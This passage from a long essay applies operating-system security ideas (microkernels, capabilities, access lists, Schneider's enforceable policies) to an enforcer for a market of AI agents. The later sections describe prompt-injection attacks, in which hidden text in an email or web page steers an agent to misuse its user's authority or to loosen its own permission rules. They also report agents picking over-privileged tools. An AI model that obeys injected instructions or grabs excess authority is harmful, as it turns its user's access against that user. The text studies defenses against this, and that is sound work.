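A built-in policy with adjustable settings works well as long as the policy suits everyone. As Liedtke pointed out, it fails when someone needs a new kind of policy that the settings can't produce. For example, Mach let outside programs decide how to store and fetch pages but kept control of main memory in the kernel, and multimedia servers turned out to need that control.

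Liedtke, in *µ-Kernels Must And Can Be Small*, gave four reasons why including many policies in a kernel and letting users choose doesn't work: the policies contradict one another, there are too many useful ones, nobody knows which ones future programs will need, and every addition makes the kernel larger and slower. The same reasons apply to a market enforcer with built-in refund policies for food, software and antiques. Some goods, such as a restored jukebox that comes with software, will eventually fall under more than one of these policies.

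### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) gave a different reason for keeping functions out of a system's shared layer. Some functions need knowledge that only the programs at the two ends have, so the layer between them can't perform those functions completely.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The disk may misread the file, a program may make a mistake while copying it, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. To be sure of the copy, the receiving program has to read it back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does) and have the sender compare it with the original's. Once the programs do this, a more reliable network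 means fewer retries but doesn't make the final copy any more correct.

Programmers at MIT assumed that their network was reliable because it checked data on each hop between machines. But one of the machines that relayed the data swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying from one part of its memory to another, where no check applied. Over time these errors corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

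Delivery receipts have a similar weakness. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed each message it delivered, but this was of little use without confirmation that the receiving program had acted on the message, which only that program could provide. In the market, the courier's record shows at best that a parcel reached the buyer's door. If the buyer ordered a lamp, somebody still has to open the box and see whether the lamp works. An enforcer that inspected every parcel would catch some mistakes, but a careful buyer would still check the contents.

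The end-to-end argument is weaker when the two ends have opposing interests. An accurate copy of a file serves both ends of a transfer, but a buyer who has received a good lamp can gain by denying it. Saltzer and colleagues discussed a comparable case, in which programs encrypt their own messages to keep outsiders from reading them. This doesn't stop a misbehaving program from deliberately sending out secrets, so a designer might also want the network to encrypt everything. Saltzer and colleagues treated this as a separate requirement and described the end-to-end argument as a guideline, not an absolute rule. An enforcer exists mainly to restrain the ends, so the argument is a stronger case against services such as parcel inspection than against enforcement itself.

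### Eight functions in the market

Suppose the market has to guarantee Rules 1 to 3 (no spending of others' money, no payment before a recorded delivery, no paid order left unsettled) among agents that don't trust one another. Applying Liedtke's test to eight functions that the enforcer might perform gives this division:

| Function | Stays in the enforcer | Can move outside |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unique account numbers; checking which account sent a request | Names, profiles, proof of who owns an account |
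| Message delivery | Receiving requests addressed to the enforcer | All conversation between agents |
| Balances | One authoritative record of who holds each coin | Budgets, loans, bookkeeping |
| Escrow | A lock on the buyer's payment | Choice of courier |
| Pricing | Nothing | Everything |
| Reputation | Nothing | Competing rating services |
| Dispute judgement | Carrying out one judge's verdict; a deadline | Hearing evidence and deciding |
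| Watching for rival enforcers | Nothing | Everything, if anyone wants it |

Identity and balances clearly belong in the enforcer. If two registries could issue the same account number, the enforcer couldn't tell whose money it was moving. If two ledgers recorded the same coin, its owner could spend it twice. Pricing and reputation can clearly stay outside, because competing versions don't interfere with the three rules, though a rating service needs the enforcer's account numbers to identify whom it is rating.

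AI agents can encrypt their own messages, and the delay this adds is negligible next to the time they take to write them. Liedtke's objection to the overhead of encryption therefore does not apply to message delivery between agents, and the enforcer needs to carry only the requests it has to act on.

The enforcer has to hold the coins in escrow, which means keeping a payment until the goods arrive. If a buyer instead paid 40 coins to an independent escrow agent, the agent could keep them. It wouldn't have broken Rule 1, because the coins became its own when the buyer transferred them, but the buyer would have lost the money without any delivery. The enforcer therefore needs a lock that can release the coins only to the seller or back to the buyer. Outsiders, such as a courier, can still supply the information that decides between the two. A dishonest courier could get the coins sent to the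 wrong party, perhaps for a bribe, but could not take them directly.

Suppose the lamp arrives broken. Rule 2 sets only the earliest time for payment, so the enforcer can keep the coins locked while somebody judges the dispute. Any number of judges can compete for this work, provided that the buyer and seller name one when they place the order. The enforcer carries out only that judge's verdict, so it doesn't need to know anything about lamps.

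Rule 3 also requires every lock to have a deadline and a default outcome, because otherwise the coins would stay locked for ever if the judge never answered. If there is no record of delivery, Rule 2 forbids payment, so the default has to be a refund. If there is a record, the default could be to pay the seller or to refund the buyer, and each favours one side. The enforcer can leave that choice to the parties by refusing any order that doesn't specify a deadline and a default.

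The three rules don't require the enforcer to watch for rivals. Someone could open another market with its own enforcer and money without affecting this market's ledger.

So far, the enforcer needs little more than a table of accounts, some locks and a clock. But suppose the founders also require that no rival enforcer ever arise. By Liedtke's test, the surveillance this requires belongs inside the enforcer, because allowing competing versions would defeat the requirement. If competing firms did the inspections, anyone building a rival would hire the most lenient firm, or none. The enforcer would therefore need the right to inspect any data centre in the world, including those that had never dealt with the market.

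Narrower wording avoids most of this. If the founders require only that no rival can alter the market's ledger, the enforcer has to resist tampering but doesn't have to look for rivals. This may not help much with a night watchman, which has to be stronger than any rival.

Adding Rule 4, the ban on secret price-fixing, would also enlarge the enforcer, because message delivery would have to move inside it. People can use Liedtke's test to identify what a requirement would add to the enforcer, but they still have to decide whether the requirement is worth the addition.

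### What L4's designers kept and dropped

Engineers have completely rewritten L4 about a dozen times, and it runs on billions of devices, so they have had many chances to find out which of Liedtke's choices were mistakes. *L4 Microkernels* (Heiser and Elphinstone, 2016) reviews the first twenty years and reports that minimality survived as the main principle. Device drivers also still run as ordinary programs, except for a few such as the timer driver, which the kernel uses to take the processor back from a program whose turn is over.

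The designers dropped several features that assumed a particular way of organising programs. The original L4 controlled communication by dividing programs into "clans", each with a "chief". Messages within a clan travelled freely, but the kernel redirected any message that crossed a clan's border to the chief, which could inspect or block it. Liedtke had left this out of his minimal set but defended it as adding little overhead, because checking whether a message crossed a border took only two processor cycles. The redirection itself added substantial overhead, though, and in systems with strict rules about which programs could communicate, almost every program needed its own chief. Heiser and Elphinstone wrote that clans and chiefs were probably the feature "most cursed" by people building on L4. Modern versions instead use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a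 resource and grant the right to use it in stated ways.

An enforcer that routed all messages between agents through supervisors could run into the same trouble.

L4's designers had just as little success with time limits on messages. The limits were meant to protect programs from partners that never replied, but nobody found a good way to choose them, and in practice programmers used only zero and infinity. This suggests that the market's deadlines could also be hard to set. Buyers and sellers know roughly how long a delivery takes, but they may be no better than programmers at guessing how long a dispute will last.

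Liedtke's scheme for sharing memory had a different weakness. The kernel had to record every mapping, so two programs working together could map the same page into each other's address spaces repeatedly until the records used up the kernel's memory. Even without an attack, the records took up 25% to 50% of kernel memory in the systems that Heiser and Elphinstone's team examined. In seL4, a program that wants the kernel to create something has to supply the memory for it. The market would need a similar precaution, since an agent that could open escrow locks for free might open enough of them to exhaust the enforcer's memory.

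The designers also made exceptions to minimality. They added notifications, simple signals that let programs coordinate without waiting for one another. Heiser and Elphinstone admitted that these are "strictly not minimal", because other mechanisms could imitate them, but considered them essential for making good use of processors that run several programs at once.

### The problem of time

Every version of L4 kept scheduling in the kernel, with a built-in policy for deciding which program runs next. The policy usually runs higher-priority programs first and takes turns among programs of equal priority. Heiser and Elphinstone called this "a gross heresy" against the principle of keeping policy out of the kernel. All attempts to move scheduling outside had been too slow, incomplete, or suitable only for special cases.

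Programs can use different parts of memory at once, but only one can use a processor core at any moment. Something has to choose which one, thousands of times a second. An outside program would need the processor before it could make that choice.

Engineers have made some progress since. *Scheduling-context capabilities* (Lyons, Mcleod and colleagues, 2018) represents processor time in seL4 as objects that programs can hold, so the system can isolate programs from each other in time as well as in memory. *ghOSt* (2021) describes a way for ordinary programs to set scheduling policy on Linux, and cites an earlier scheduler, designed for a mix of long and short requests, that improved throughput and the slowest response times about tenfold. *Policy/mechanism separation in the Warehouse-Scale OS* (2023) goes further by proposing that large data centres move policy decisions off individual servers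 altogether. So scheduling may be less of an exception than it looked in 2016, although some part of the system still has to act at each instant.

The market has the same problem with the order of requests. Suppose an account holds 50 coins and its owner has authorised two assistants to spend from it. If both request 40 coins at nearly the same moment, the enforcer can grant only one request, and outsiders can't decide which without a rule about whose answer counts. First come, first served favours whoever has the fastest connection, though it seems neutral. The original L4 handed out a limited stock of program identifiers this way, and the first program to start typically took all of them before creating any others.

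### Who sets the first distribution

A sceptic can object that policy cannot be kept out of the enforcer even at the start. Rule 1 protects each agent's money, so the agents need opening balances, and whoever sets those balances decides who is rich. The enforcer then protects that decision, so it is hardly neutral.

Kernels have the same problem. When the RC 4000 started, one program owned all of its resources. In Liedtke's design, one address space starts with essentially all the physical memory, "by magic" as he put it, and all the others start empty.

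In both designs, though, the program that controls the initial resources is outside the kernel, so people can read it and replace it without changing the kernel. The market's founders could likewise publish a file of opening balances for the enforcer to load. The same enforcer would work whether the file divided 1,000 coins equally among the four agents or gave them all to the buyer. Yudkowsky's equal shares of the Solar System could also go into a treaty, where people could argue about them separately from the design of the Sysop.

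Publishing the distribution in a separate file seems a good answer to the claim that an enforcer must contain the choice of distribution. People who object to the distribution can find it and change it without rebuilding the system that protects them from theft. However, publishing the file doesn't make the choice fair or give anyone a vote on it.

They should check whether the market's founders can take coins back, as well as the amounts. In Liedtke's design, the first program can map its pages to others and later flush them, which takes the pages back without anyone's consent. If the founders kept a similar power over the coins, they could hand out equal shares and still control everyone's money. A program that grants a page instead loses it and can't take it back. Equal opening balances could therefore leave the agents in very different positions, depending on whether the founders had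 mapped or granted the coins.

The sceptic has a better argument about what agents can own. The market's enforcer protects coins but not, for example, a seller's list of customers. A file of opening balances can't change that if the enforcer has no way to record who owns a list. Hydra addressed a similar problem by letting users define new types of object and the operations that others could perform on them. Its kernel protected these in the same way as the built-in types. An enforcer built like this could protect customer lists once somebody had defined them. People would still have to decide whether the definition binds agents who never accepted it, such as a rival seller who has compiled the same list independently.

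## Giving agents limited authority through capabilities

Rule 1 stops the courier from spending the buyer's coins, but sometimes the buyer wants the courier to spend them. Suppose the courier charges 5 coins, due on delivery, and the buyer will be busy that day. Capabilities, which replaced clans and chiefs in L4, let the buyer lend the courier a small amount of authority that nobody has to watch. If the buyer instead gave the courier free use of the account and asked the enforcer to watch for suspicious payments, the enforcer would have to read and judge all of the courier's transactions, which is a lot of new work for a 5-coin payment.

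### From creation to revocation

The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces capabilities to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. In their design, the supervisor keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to one thing, such as a segment (a block of stored information), and specifies whether the computation may, for example, read it, write to it or run it as a program. The computation refers to entries by number, such as item 3, but can't edit the list directly, so it can't change "read" to "write" or make up a new entry.

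When a computation creates a segment, the supervisor adds an entry for it to the computation's list and marks the segment as owned. Each use of the segment has to match the entry. If a computation tries something its list doesn't allow, the system suspends the offending process and alerts the computation that set it up. A computation can also copy entries from its list to the list of another computation it has set up, and can later erase the copies. A copy can carry fewer rights than the original, such as the right to run a program without reading its code, but not more.

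Rights such as "read" and "write" are too coarse for a delivery fee. For finer control, the 1966 design has a capability that lets its holder start one procedure at a fixed entry point. The procedure runs with its own list of capabilities, so it can change data that its caller cannot access.

For the courier's token, suppose the buyer has 500 coins in the account and another 40 in escrow for the lamp. The buyer asks the enforcer for a token that authorizes two steps, once each: recording the delivery of this order, then moving 5 coins from the buyer's account to the courier's. When the courier presents the token, the enforcer checks that it is on the courier's list and unused, carries out both steps, and crosses it off. A courier who falls ill can pass the whole token to a colleague, or pass on the right to record the delivery and keep the right to the fee. The buyer can cancel the token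 until someone uses it.

A dishonest courier could throw the lamp in the river and use the token anyway. The false record would release the 40 coins in escrow to the seller, and the courier would collect the fee, so the buyer would lose 45 coins. With free use of the account, the courier could also have taken the other 495. The enforcer limits the loss without knowing anything else about the courier, such as what the courier earns or buys.

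### Access lists and the confused deputy

Most systems use access lists instead. An access list is a column in the table of permissions that Anderson's panel described. The column for the buyer's account lists everyone who may spend from it. A capability list is a row, and the courier's row lists everything the courier may use. Since both come from the same table, it may seem to make no difference which one a system stores.

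*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler (a program that translates code) was stored in a directory called SYSX and had permission to write files there so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it replace the bills with debugging output.

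Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it drew authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. Tymshare could have made the compiler check for the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler for each new one. Instead, the programmers added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using. Some programs then turned out to need more than two sources of authority. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

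In a capability system, the user gives the compiler a capability to the output file instead of the file's name. A user who has no capability to the billing file can't pass one on. The compiler uses a separate capability for its statistics, so it never has to work out whose authority applies. Hardy added that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special mechanisms. That would make them attractive for a small enforcer, although Hardy gave no figures and worked for a company that had built such a system.

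AI agents can easily become confused deputies. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads the text carries them out with its user's authority. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common frameworks for building agents. The frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent has. These controls are the "gates" of the title, and they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. By default, the frameworks did not check whether each call was authorised, so an agent with an email tool could send any email to anyone.

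Capabilities alone don't solve this problem. The compiler's programmer could specify which capability to use for statistics and which for debugging, but a language model reads its user's request and the attacker's text together, and may use the user's capability to do what the attacker asks. The agent must therefore either hold no dangerous capability once it has read hostile text, or hold only capabilities so narrow that the attacker gains little from them.

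### Three claims against capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) argues against three common claims about capabilities: that they are equivalent to access control lists, that they cannot confine a program, and that nobody can revoke them.

The claim of equivalence is true of the table at a single moment. It doesn't cover how the table changes over time, or whether a program has to name a thing separately from showing its right to use it, which is the separation that caused Tymshare to lose its bills.

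Tokens that are just strings of characters, like passwords, raise a worry about confinement, because a program that holds one can copy it to anyone. PocketOS's coding agent could use a token it found on a user's machine because reading the token was enough to use it. But a kernel can keep capabilities apart from ordinary data. A program can then pass a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to reach, so two programs with no path between them can't share anything. The market's agents talk over networks that the enforcer doesn't control, so the market's tokens should be entries in the enforcer's records, which agents can transfer only by asking the enforcer.

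To be able to revoke access later, the buyer can give the courier a capability to a small go-between program that passes requests on to the account. The buyer keeps the power to turn that program off. Once the buyer does so, the courier's capability stops working, and so do any copies the courier has given to others. This works well, but the buyer has to set up the program before handing anything over.

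### Predicting how far authority can spread

Before the market opens, its founders might want to know whether any series of steps the rules permit could give a seller the right to spend from the buyer's account. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no procedure can answer this kind of question for every system, even under "surprisingly weak assumptions".

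Their model consists of the table of permissions and a set of commands. Each command checks the table for certain rights and, if it finds them, adds or removes rights, parties or things. These commands can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any computation. Rothstein (2005) outlines the proof in a lecture. Roughly, each square of the tape becomes a party in the table, the symbol on the square becomes a right, and the commands copy the machine's moves. A final command gives the seller the right to spend, but only if the machine stops. A procedure that could always determine whether the seller will get that right could also determine whether any given computation will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

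Some markets are still predictable despite this result. If the rules let nobody create or transfer rights, the founders can find the answer by reading the table. Harrison and colleagues also showed that the question can be answered in restricted cases, such as when each command makes only one change. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected a mistake in the analysis of how hard that case is. The 1976 proof had wrongly assumed that removing rights could be ignored.

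A stricter set of rules makes prediction easy. In 1977 Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder studied the take-grant model, which represents the parties as points in a diagram and their rights as arrows. Besides ordinary rights such as "spend", the model has two special rights, "take" and "grant". If you have "take" over someone, you can copy any right they hold, and if you have "grant" over someone, you can give them any right you hold. Anyone can also give up rights, or create a new point and choose their rights over it.

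When all the parties can act, one party can obtain a right if another already holds it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two, whichever way the arrows point. A computer can check this in linear time, so a diagram ten times as large takes about ten times as long.

Rights can pass in either direction between two agents, even if only one has "take" over the other. Suppose the buyer has "take" over the courier, and the courier has no rights over the buyer. The courier creates an empty box, with both "take" and "grant" over it. The buyer uses "take" to copy the courier's "grant" over the box, then puts the right to spend into the box. The courier takes that right out and can now spend the buyer's money.

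The calculation shows the worst case, which requires everyone along the chain to cooperate, including the buyer. Planning for it is sensible if a hidden instruction might fool the buyer's agent into cooperating.

The founders could let couriers with good ratings approve one another's tokens, or add an exception for holidays. Each rule might be useful, but enough of them could make it impossible to work out who might end up with which rights. If the founders keep to a few fixed rules for passing tokens on, then before they switch the enforcer on, they can list everyone who could ever obtain a given right. That seems worth considerable inconvenience for a system with power over everyone else.

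Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use a related proof to argue that fixed permissions cannot govern AI agents. They imagine an agent that runs some computation and deletes everything if the computation ever stops. No verifier can always tell in advance whether such an agent will try to delete anything. This is true, but a monitor can refuse the deletion when the request arrives without having predicted it. Their email example is better evidence for their view. An agent with permission to read a mailbox can use that same permission to summarise meeting notes or to look for password-reset links.

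### Permission and authority

In the thesis *Robust Composition* (2006), Mark Miller distinguished permission from authority. An agent's permissions are what it may do directly, while its authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through others who act on its requests.

Suppose the buyer has a bookkeeping agent that pays any invoice under 20 coins. The courier has no permission to spend from the buyer's account, but it can move up to 19 of the buyer's coins at a time by sending invoices. The table doesn't show this ability because it depends on how the bookkeeper behaves, and the take-grant calculation doesn't show it because no right changes hands.

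One agent's behaviour can also reduce another's authority. If the bookkeeper pays only invoices that the buyer has approved, the courier cannot get a false one paid. If the bookkeeper is an ordinary program, somebody can confirm this by reading its code. This is much harder to confirm for a language model, so a cautious designer would assume that the bookkeeper might do anything its permissions allow, whoever asks. On that assumption, the courier's authority includes everything the bookkeeper is permitted to do.

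*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes looking for such combinations of permissions at the design stage, across all of a company's agents. This can identify combinations that need an approval step or a redesign before any agent uses them.

### Least privilege for language-model agents

Without outside limits, AI agents often take more authority than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than they needed more than 30% of the time. Several recent systems enforce least privilege from outside the model. They differ mainly in who or what decides which privileges a task needs, and when.

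*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide whether to grant access but calculates what access to request. Services such as Gmail divide access into "scopes", each of which opens a set of operations. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope finds the set of scopes that covers the plan and opens the fewest operations in total. The user can allow the request once, for the session or always, or refuse it. MiniScope keeps the user's real passwords and tokens away from the agent and checks every call.

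In one example, a user asks an agent to answer an email that says "Delete this email after replying". The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests full access to the mailbox, and the user can see that something is wrong. If the user refuses, the email isn't deleted, but the reply isn't sent either.

MiniScope adds only 1–6% to running time. Zhu and colleagues measured how small the permissions were, but not how many attacks succeeded. When asked to choose the smallest permissions, commercial language models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, although this comparison treats MiniScope's answer as correct. MiniScope's calculation also showed that six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested access to 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32, and the extra ones included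 changing and deleting messages. *SkillScope* (2026) found excess permissions in 6,590 of 68,312 "skills", or add-on packages for agents.

The smallest permission isn't always well defined. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope does not discuss whether its optimum is unique. Suppose an agent needs to read messages, and one scope that allows this also gives access to contacts, while another also gives access to the calendar. Neither scope contains the other, so neither is plainly smaller. Counting operations can break some ties, but by that measure one operation that empties a mailbox counts as smaller than three that read its labels. Developers can use a different formula, but then they have to decide which harms matter most.

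Confirmation prompts interrupt users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which is designed to reduce these prompts by turning each answer into a reusable boundary, covering factors such as where data may go and how sensitive it is. On 984 test traces, it let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real sessions, it missed 13 of 291 such calls.

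A language model can write the permissions instead. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) combines general rules written by people with task-specific rules written by a model, and ordinary code checks every call against both. An agent told to pay Apple can at first look up recipients. Once it has found Apple's account number, the rules narrow so that it can pay only that account. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 41.2% to 2.2%, with little change in how many tasks the agent finished. On a second benchmark, where attackers could also plant a malicious tool, model-written rules cut the rate from 70.3% to 7.3%, and a list of trusted tools drawn up by people cut it to zero.

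Progent's weak point is that the model updates the rules after reading text that an attacker may have written. When attackers added a line telling the model to permit the tools they needed, the success rate of attacks on the banking agent rose from 2.8% to 12.5%. With some weaker models managing the rules, updates made attacks considerably more successful. But without updates, the rules can be too tight. On office-chat tasks, updates raised the share of tasks completed from 61.9% to 90.5%. Progent also increased the average task time from 4.5 to 13.25 seconds. Updating the rules added 7.2 seconds, writing the initial rules added 1.55, and checking tool calls added 0.002.

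According to Progent's designers, CaMeL, also from 2025, works out the steps and the flow of data from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything untrusted. A special interpreter then keeps untrusted data from changing the steps. CaMeL therefore has trouble with tasks such as "do whatever this email asks", where the steps depend on what the email says. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a looser version of the idea to coding agents. Its system sets a ceiling on authority before the agent sees any of the project's files, and gives each helper agent a share of the authority under that ceiling.

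Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves what monitors of this kind can guarantee. The computer-checked proofs compare an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys injected instructions. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the twin. One theorem concerns a "fence", which, once the agent first reads untrusted text, permanently removes every tool an injection could use. With a fence, every plan is secure in this sense, provided that each injection triggers a single call and the model's timing doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.

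A fenced agent can summarise an email but can't answer it. The comparison with the twin doesn't reveal this loss, because the twin can't answer either. Dongol points out that a monitor that refused every call would pass the test. Requiring user approval is less restrictive, but the approval needs to be specific. If a user approves the use of the "send" tool, an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact reply prevents this, because only that reply can be sent. For the same reason, the courier's token should name the amount and the order rather than permit any payment.

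Dongol's theorems cover leaks of information, but not attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, such as a theft of coins. The capabilities in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) are closer to the courier's token, because each authorises one specific action. Each specifies the tool, the operation, a budget and an expiry date, and the system uses it up before the action runs. Text from outside can supply a detail such as a file path, if trusted code checks it first, but it cannot choose the tool or mark an action as approved. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Some of the other 169 would presumably have failed even without the checks.

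These systems are hard to rank because their reported results cover different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Even a perfect check on each call can miss a problem with the task as a whole. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes an agent whose calls are all permitted even though the evidence behind the task has become outdated.

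### Favours, persuasion and outside power

In the market, the seller may have no token for the buyer's account and no way to get one, but can still pay the courier to record a false delivery. Although the enforcer can refuse to transfer the courier's token to the seller, it can't stop the courier from using it on the seller's behalf. The agent systems offer little evidence about this problem. Zhu and colleagues studied agents working alone and left groups to future work, and Dongol's proofs also exclude groups. An enforcer needs to know most about groups, because its job concerns what agents do to one another.

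People can also hand over authority because an agent has persuaded them to. MiniScope's guarantee assumes that the user makes sound decisions about permissions, and Zhu and colleagues accept that real users will sometimes approve too much. Someone who has already approved dozens of requests that day may not read the next one, and a very persuasive agent might win approval even from a user who is paying attention. Narrow tokens limit the damage from each bad decision, but they can't stop a user from making many of them.

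An enforcer can cancel only the capabilities it issued, and some agents have power from other sources. A program on a capability system starts with only the capabilities on its list, whereas the courier arrives with a van, a pair of hands and perhaps some money from elsewhere. Cancelling the courier's token stops the payment but doesn't bring back the parcel. Yudkowsky's Sysop would avoid this problem because it would control all the matter in the Solar System and could issue every right to use it. Neyman's night watchman would face countries that already had armies, so it would have to destroy or seize their weapons.

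Capabilities also do not limit the enforcer that issues them. The enforcer keeps the lists of tokens, so it could add a token for the buyer's whole account to its own list. The buyer can lend the courier 5 coins without trusting it with the other 495, but still has to trust the enforcer with all 500.

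## Which rules a monitor can enforce

A token can stop the courier from taking more than 5 coins, but it can't make a seller settle an order or stop two sellers from agreeing on a price. Whether an enforcer can secure a rule depends partly on whether a violation happens at a definite moment. A theft does, but if a seller promises to deliver "eventually", there is no moment at which the seller has clearly broken the promise.

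### Rules with a definite moment of violation

A run is a finite or infinite sequence of actions. In one run of the market, the buyer orders a lamp and puts 40 coins in escrow, the courier records the delivery, and the enforcer pays the seller. A property is a set of runs. For instance, Rule 1 corresponds to the set of runs in which no agent spends another's money.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) establishes limits on what a very simple monitor can enforce. The monitor checks each action just before it happens and either allows it or halts the program permanently. Its decision is based on what has happened so far, without information about what will happen later or what could have happened instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone by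 anything that follows.

The proof follows from what the monitor can see and do. It sees only one run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks on its own. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt it at once, even if a later action would have put things right, because the program might stop before taking that action. And the monitor can halt a run only after a finite number of actions, so every forbidden run must have a finite beginning that already contains the violation. In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P,

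∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] is the first i actions of σ, and τ is any continuation. After those i actions, no continuation produces a run in P.

Rule 1 fits this definition. The forbidden beginning ends with the unauthorised transfer, and the run still contains the theft even if the thief returns the coins the next day. Rule 2 (no payment before a recorded delivery) also fits, but the enforcer needs a little memory to apply it. For each order, the enforcer can use a machine with two states, "waiting" and "delivered". The machine blocks payment to the seller until the courier's record moves it from "waiting" to "delivered".

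Several such monitors can run together and enforce all their rules. Each one only prevents certain runs, and preventing runs never breaks a safety property. The market could have one short program for Rule 1 and another for Rule 2, and people could check them separately. But an enforcer that froze every account on opening day would also satisfy both rules, so the market needs at least one rule that requires something to happen.

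### Deadlines, refunds and edit automata

Rule 3 requires every paid order to end eventually in a delivery or a refund. If the lamp hasn't arrived after a thousand days, it could still arrive the next day, so no finite record can prove a violation. This makes Rule 3 a liveness property, which means that any finite record can continue in a way that satisfies the rule. In Schneider's example, customers pay a service provider in advance. A monitor can block the provider's other actions until it has served a paying customer, but it can't make the provider act.

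A deadline of 30 days turns Rule 3 into a safety property, because every violation now happens at the end of the thirtieth day. A monitor that can only halt programs still can't enforce it, because halting the seller doesn't stop the clock. Schneider points out that a deadline measured in the program's own steps would be different, since a halted program takes no more steps. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory to cover rules like Rule 3 by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

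To meet the deadline, the enforcer has to act itself. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can do this, modelling them as edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress an action a program attempts, or insert one the program never attempted. When the thirtieth day ends without a delivery, the market's enforcer can insert a refund because it holds the coins in escrow.

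A deadline makes Rule 3 enforceable only because the rule accepts a refund in place of a delivery. The enforcer can issue a refund by itself, but a delivery depends on the seller and the courier, since the enforcer has no lamps to send.

An edit automaton can also delay actions until it can determine whether they are acceptable. Suppose the buyer wants a lamp from one seller and the rare bulb that fits it from the other, and neither is useful alone. The enforcer can appear to accept the payment for the lamp without moving any coins. If the bulb turns out to be available, the enforcer makes both payments. Otherwise, it makes neither. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

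Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to prevent violations and leave lawful runs unchanged. They proved that edit automata can do both for a class of rules called renewal properties, provided that a computer can check any finite run against the rule and that doing nothing is lawful. Under a renewal property, an endless run is lawful exactly when it keeps returning to a lawful state. This class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

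Without a deadline, Rule 3 is not a renewal property. A second order could always arrive before the enforcer settles the first, a third before it settles the second, and so on. If every order still ends eventually, the whole run is lawful, but some order is always open. An enforcer that held everything back until no order was open would wait forever. Holding back each order separately wouldn't work either, because a seller has to see an order before sending the lamp. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate the same limit with email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether it should have sent the message.

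### Price-fixing and deception

Rule 4 bans secret price coordination. One way to make this precise is to require that prices not depend on secret signals. Suppose a seller receives a secret message, "high" or "low", and then charges 30 or 40 coins. If all four combinations of message and price can occur, the price reveals nothing about the message. (A stricter version would also compare how often each combination occurs.) Now suppose a second seller always charges 40 after "high" and 30 after "low". This seller is following the message, but each of these runs could also have come from the first seller, who is innocent.

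So no single run breaks Rule 4; a violation depends on how the possible runs relate to each other. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for rules of this kind. A property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. A monitor that halts programs is unsuitable for enforcing Rule 4. Halting runs can never break a safety property, but here it could make a compliant seller violate the rule by removing two of the four combinations.

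An enforcer can still impose a stricter rule that is a safety property. Schneider's standard example forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a certain file. This keeps the file secret, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. In the market, the enforcer could forbid sellers from changing a price after receiving a private message. If a supplier then wrote to tell a seller that brass had become more expensive, the seller would have to keep selling at the old price, perhaps at a loss.

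Schneider's result doesn't cover mechanisms that can examine a program as well as watch it run. If the sellers are programs, an enforcer with copies of them could rerun one with different private messages and see whether its price changes. This might take many reruns, because language models give varying answers to the same input, and it wouldn't work on a human trader. The enforcer would also have to hold every seller's code and read every seller's private messages, which is a lot of power to grant to enforce one rule.

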